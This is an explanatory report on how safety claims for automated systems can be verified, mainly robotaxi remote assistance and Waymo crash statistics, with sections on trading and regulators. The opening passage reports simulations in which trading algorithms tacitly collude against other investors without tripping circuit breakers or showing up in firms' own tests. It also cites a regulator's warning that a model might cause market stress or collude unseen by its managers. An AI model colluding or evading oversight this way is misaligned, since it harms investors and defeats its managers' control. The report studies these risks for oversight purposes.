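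Suppose two programs know that a share priced at $100 is worth $102, and each order moves the price in proportion to its size. If they compete, each buying the most profitable amount given the other's purchases, they push the price to $101.33. If they instead buy less to maximize their joint profit, the price reaches only $101 and each earns 12.5% more. Other investors lose because they trade at a price further from the true value. This would not trigger a circuit breaker, because the price moves less than it would under competition.

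Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which such cooperation can arise. When there is little random trading, the programs can detect cheating from the price. In the example, a program that secretly bought more would push the price to $101.25 instead of $101, and its rival could respond by trading aggressively for a while. This threat keeps both cautious. When there is a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy to reveal cheating, but cooperation can still arise from poor learning. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop trying large orders. If all the programs learn this way, they all become cautious without any threat.

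The simulations show that simple learning programs can collude in a model market, but not that trading firms' programs do so in real markets, where competitors may use different methods and can enter when profits are high. If they did, a firm's own tests would probably miss it, because collusion arises between several firms' programs and each firm normally tests only its own.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It said a model might also learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it, or collude without its managers knowing. The committee did not report that any of this had happened. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, firms said that only 2% of their uses of AI made fully autonomous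 decisions.

A circuit breaker should trigger if many programs sell together, because prices would fall quickly. But the halt would help only if someone was willing to buy when trading resumed. If most firms relied on similar models, their programs might start selling again after the 15-minute halt. People and programs with different strategies would have to buy, as longer-term investors did in 2010.

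Later official work has focused on finding out what firms are doing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. Such tests could show whether similar models would sell at the same time. Detecting collusion would need records closer to those Kirilenko and colleagues used, which identify the account behind every trade. It would also need a comparison of what several firms' programs earn with what they would earn if they competed.

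## How a safety claim could be verified in deployment

To show that its remote staff keep a fleet safe, a company needs separate evidence for each step from detecting a hazard to resolving it. Auditors can review drives in which the car never requested help to find hazards that should have triggered a request. Waiting times during the busiest minutes show whether someone was available to respond. Test requests with known answers measure how often staff make mistakes, and drills and incident logs show whether fallbacks work and what harm they cause.

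### How many faultless tests are enough

Suppose agents answer n test requests without a mistake. If their true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 faultless tests, and more if the agents make mistakes.

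| Mistakes | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Agents that meet the error limit can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no mistakes in 3,000 trials. Agents with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would make at least one mistake 78% of the time. A company should therefore plan a larger test. It should also fix the test's size in advance, because extending it after each mistake until the agents pass weakens the guarantee.

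Handling 3,000 requests at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours of agents' time, which is very little for a service with 70 people on duty. But a nuclear crew doing two simulated accidents a day would need more than four years to complete the same number of trials.

Tests of the same person are not fully independent. If 100 agents answer 30 requests each, and the correlation between one agent's answers is 0.05, the 3,000 tests are worth roughly

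3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 1,220

independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.25%. The company also needs this many tests for each dangerous type of request.

### Hazards that the trigger misses

Reviewers could watch a random sample of driving in which the car did not ask for help. This would give an unbiased estimate of how often the car misses a hazard, but the sample would contain few rare faults. If reviewers examine 3,000 random miles and find no missed hazard, the true rate could still be one per 1,000 miles, or 4,000 a week for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

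California's new reports of hard braking may be a better place to look for cases where a car should have requested help. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. The company must name the object that caused the braking, or state that the software recognized none. Hard braking without an earlier request for help deserves a review, although it does not prove that the trigger for requesting help failed, since a child may have run into the road. However, according to the California State Assembly, this duty covers only vehicles with a testing permit.

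Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices can reveal violations that happen when the car's software has high confidence, as happened with Waymo's cars in Austin before the recall.

Comparing two independent sources can also help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 40 violations and a school district finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The company found two-thirds of the district's cases. If it also found two-thirds of all cases, there were 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same cases, such as those on quiet streets.

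### Waiting times and shared shocks

An annual average can hide a short but severe failure. If agents receive 100,000 requests a day and answer 0.1% of them too late, they give 36,500 late answers a year. A two-hour blackout that added another 10,000 would raise the annual share only to 0.13%, even though all 10,000 would occur in one city at about the same time. A company should therefore report how long cars waited during the worst ten minutes of each month and how many were waiting.

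It should also count requests that nobody answered, because a car that eventually drives on by itself may have blocked the road while it waited. If 60 cars get an answer after five seconds and 40 drive on by themselves after two minutes, the average wait is five seconds for answered requests but 51 seconds for all cars.

Ordinary records are also too short to show how often severe shocks occur. By the 3/n rule, three years without a citywide blackout are consistent with an average of as many as one a year. A stress test creates severe conditions deliberately. For example, Waymo could replay the requests from 20 December 2025 to its present staff, add telephone calls from emergency dispatchers and take one of its centres offline.

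A cheaper version would send a tenth of the requests to a tenth of the staff. Small teams cope worse when requests happen to arrive close together, so this test would be too pessimistic in that respect. But it would not show whether the software that assigns requests can handle the full load. Either version tests only one scenario, and a worse emergency could still overwhelm the service.

### Wrong answers when danger is rare

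People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2005 with a task resembling baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among images of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Later tests gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer. Many of the misses may therefore have been slips by people used to answering "no". But Wolfe's group found that allowing corrections did not remove the effect in harder searches. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added cases with known outcomes to radiologists' ordinary breast-screening work, where cancer is rare.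 The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half the cases they read showed cancer.

A company that plants test requests can therefore measure a lower miss rate than its agents would have without them. Suppose one real request in a hundred shows a danger, and the company adds enough tests to raise this to one in ten. If agents behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss 16% of dangers with the tests and 30% without them. Nobody has shown that the frequency of dangers affects remote agents to the same degree. When a car sends a request about a particular bus, the agent already knows where to look, which should make the task easier than searching a cluttered image.

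The company could avoid distorting the result by planting only one test in every 1,000 requests, much as the radiology study kept cancers rare. Collecting 3,000 tests would then take 3 million requests. Of the two illustrative fleets described earlier, the one with 1.6 million requests a week would finish in under two weeks, and the one with 80,000 a week would need about nine months.

Alternatively, the company could plant many tests permanently. Agents would then see dangers often, and their performance on real requests might improve, provided they could not tell the tests from real requests. The measured rate would fairly reflect their performance for as long as the programme continued. The tests would also give agents some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators of automated systems lose.

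A safe testing system would withdraw planted requests whenever real ones started to queue. But the tests would then miss the busiest periods, when agents are probably most likely to make mistakes. The company could instead have a second agent review a sample of real answers from those periods afterwards. Disagreements would reveal many errors, though not those that both agents made.

### Fallbacks in drills and incident logs

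A fallback log should record where each machine stopped, for how long and whom it obstructed. California's immobilization reports cover much of this for cars that somebody had to move. They also record whether the company first tried remote assistance, and whether several of its cars were blocking lanes within 50 metres of one another. Under that limit, cars stranded by the same power cut at intersections 200 metres apart would not count as a group. The reports also omit cases where remote assistance succeeded, so nobody can use them to calculate how often it fails.

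A company could run a drill in which it orders 100 empty cars out of a district at night and times how long the last one takes to leave, then repeat it with a poor network connection. Because drills are expensive, a company can run only enough of them to support weak statistical claims. Thirty successful drills in a row would show that fewer than about one in ten fails, but a single failure could reveal a fault that needs fixing.

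### From 275 million miles to Waymo's crash record

The alternative to measuring each link is to count crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles this would take. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to cover

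3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The California State Assembly's paper counts two deaths reported to the federal regulator since 2021 across all driverless-vehicle companies. Comparisons of injuries are more informative because injuries are more common than deaths.

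Waymo publishes such a comparison for the 220.6 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to March 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
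| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles, up to June, and reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones. A peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it shows 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

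The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.66, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower.

Other limits are harder to correct. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. If Waymo's cars drive at night more than other cars do, the comparison understates their advantage. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data for comparing its cars with taxi drivers instead. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figure for serious crashes is based on about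 three events where the benchmark predicts 50, so the true reduction could be from about 82% to 99%.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on similar city streets, but weaker evidence about fallback stops. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car touched nothing, because police data would not include that car either. The comparison therefore misses a collision between two other cars avoiding a stationary robotaxi, and it doesn't count delayed ambulances. The reduction in injury crashes was also smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%.

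### What oversight adds

Waymo's crash rate reflects the combined effect of its cars, its remote agents and its decisions about when to suspend service. Excellent cars with useless agents could have the same crash rate as less capable cars whose agents prevent a crash every week. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers therefore cannot show whether the company could safely halve its remote staff.

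Randomly withholding help from half the fleet would separate the two effects, but it would be dangerous and slow. If agents prevented a tenth of injury crashes, the experiment would need about 1.9 billion miles with help and 1.9 billion without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 18 years.

A safer method would compare decisions instead of crashes. Before each agent's answer arrived, the software would record what it would have done without one. Reviewers who did not know which choice came from the agent would then judge both. Suppose agents changed the plan in 2,000 cases, avoiding a dangerous move in 450 and causing one in 50. Oversight would have prevented 400 more dangerous moves than it caused. Such a record for dark traffic signals would have shown whether Waymo reduced safety by dropping most of its confirmation checks.

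This method doesn't show what the rejected choice would have led to. Randomizing between two acceptable forms of oversight avoids that problem. For example, a company could randomly require approval from either one agent or two before a car passes a school bus. About 8,000 requests in each group would usually reveal a fall in wrong approvals from one in 1,000 to almost none. The car would need a separate safeguard to stop it from acting on a wrong approval during the experiment.

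### Evidence that expires

A new software release can make old evidence irrelevant, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it introduced the school bus fault. New evidence accumulates slowly. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 16 million in four weeks. If it has no serious-injury crashes in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such crashes is 0.19 per million miles, only slightly below the human benchmark of 0.23. The earlier 220 million miles support a stronger claim about the new release only if engineers can show that the changes did not affect what made the cars safe.

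As a fleet grows, a blackout strands more cars in the same streets, even if each car is as safe as before. Having fewer agents can also invalidate the measured waiting times, and rewording a question can invalidate the measured error rate. A company should therefore state the software version, the largest fleet and the smallest team for which its evidence holds.

California's rules cover only some of these changes. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply again before its cars enter a new area, use a new type of road, change their operating hours or drive more than 15 miles per hour faster. It must also file changes to training and any vehicles it adds. Neither list includes a new software release or a reduction in the number of agents on duty. The company must resubmit its safety case to renew the permit every two years, but a robotaxi fleet can change greatly in that time.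 For commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated safety case, with data from road tests or simulation, when a company applies to amend its operating conditions.

### A safety case for an oversight scheme

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organization UL, describes how to build and assess a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. An independent assessor has to check the developer's argument, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has to reconsider the claim.

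Applied to a robotaxi team, the approach could look like this, with illustrative thresholds.

| Claim | Evidence | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| The car flags 99% of hazards that need help | 300 known hazards, all flagged | Outsiders report a new kind of missed hazard |
| Agents answer 99.9% of urgent requests in time | Waiting times in the worst ten minutes, and a blackout replay | The number of cars per agent exceeds the tested level |
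| Agents answer 99.9% of dangerous questions correctly | 3,000 planted requests | The questions, display or training change |
| 99% of fallbacks avoid serious obstruction | A log of every stop, and clearance drills | The cars start using a new type of road |

If failures are independent, these claims together imply that oversight stops about 98% of hazards and that the trigger and the fallback cause most of the remaining failures. The table also shows where the evidence is thinnest. A company may struggle to collect 300 hazards that represent those its cars will meet.

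California now requires a safety case for both testing and commercial service. For driverless cars, the safety case must describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly agents respond, what they can see and how they train. It must also give the average and maximum network delay and the tests showing that the service can tolerate them. Separately, the company must explain how it decides how many agents to have available. The rules cover the right subjects but set no maximum response time for a car's request and no maximum error rate.

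The California DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, but it does not have to. The final rules require the company to submit a description of its evidence, whereas an earlier draft appears to have required the evidence itself to be sufficient. A reviewer could learn from a description that the company ran 3,000 tests, but would need the test records to check whether those tests were realistic.

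### What companies publish and what they withhold

Waymo publishes more about crashes than about human help, and the new Californian rules only partly correct the imbalance.

| Availability | Data |
|---|---|
| Published | Miles by city, crash rates, and the federal report numbers of the crashes behind them |
| Sent to regulators, wholly or partly confidential | Safety cases, and reports of stops lasting two minutes or more |
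| Withheld from the public | Request rates, how often agents change a car's plan, their error rates and waiting times in emergencies |

Outside researchers can use the federal report numbers to check Waymo's calculations, but nothing comparable exists for remote assistance. A company that submits a safety case to California must mark its confidential business information, justify each deletion and provide a redacted copy, which the state may release. Whether the public learns the response times therefore depends partly on what the company removes and whether the DMV accepts its reasons. The California Public Utilities Commission, which receives the reports of long stops, has not changed its requirements, according to Inside Global Tech.

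The new monthly reports to the DMV cover mileage and immobilizations for test and commercial fleets. They replace disengagement reports, which counted the times a test vehicle's automatic driving switched off because of a fault or a safety concern. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over after a system failure, but the rules don't require a monthly count of requests for remote help or of wrong answers to them.

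In other sectors, what becomes public depends largely on why someone investigated. NuScale's trial results are public because the company needed approval for a smaller crew. Enforcement actions made the details of Knight's and Citigroup's controls public, while the FCA's review of ten trading firms described their controls without naming the firms.

### Minimum evidence for each sector

A regulator could ask for the following before accepting a safety claim, and again after any change that might affect it.

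| Sector | From ordinary operation | From stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Missed hazards, worst waiting times, wrong answers that set a stopped car moving, and the length of every obstruction | A citywide blackout with emergency calls arriving at the same time |
| Aircraft with automatic recovery | Ground collisions and needless interventions per flying hour, and time spent with the system off | Faulty sensors and errors in the terrain data |
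| Nuclear plants with small crews | Missed alarms, and the time crews take over each important action | One event affecting every reactor while one operator is away from the control room |
| Electricity grids | False and missed alarms, remaining voltage-control capacity, and plants with wrong protection settings | Several generators disconnecting within seconds at high voltage |
| Trading firms | Limits changed or overridden, orders blocked, and time from alert to stop | Faulty orders sent through a copy of the whole system during a data failure |
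| Exchanges | Time taken to halt every linked market, and trading conditions before and after each halt | A crash at the opening while the main index is unavailable |
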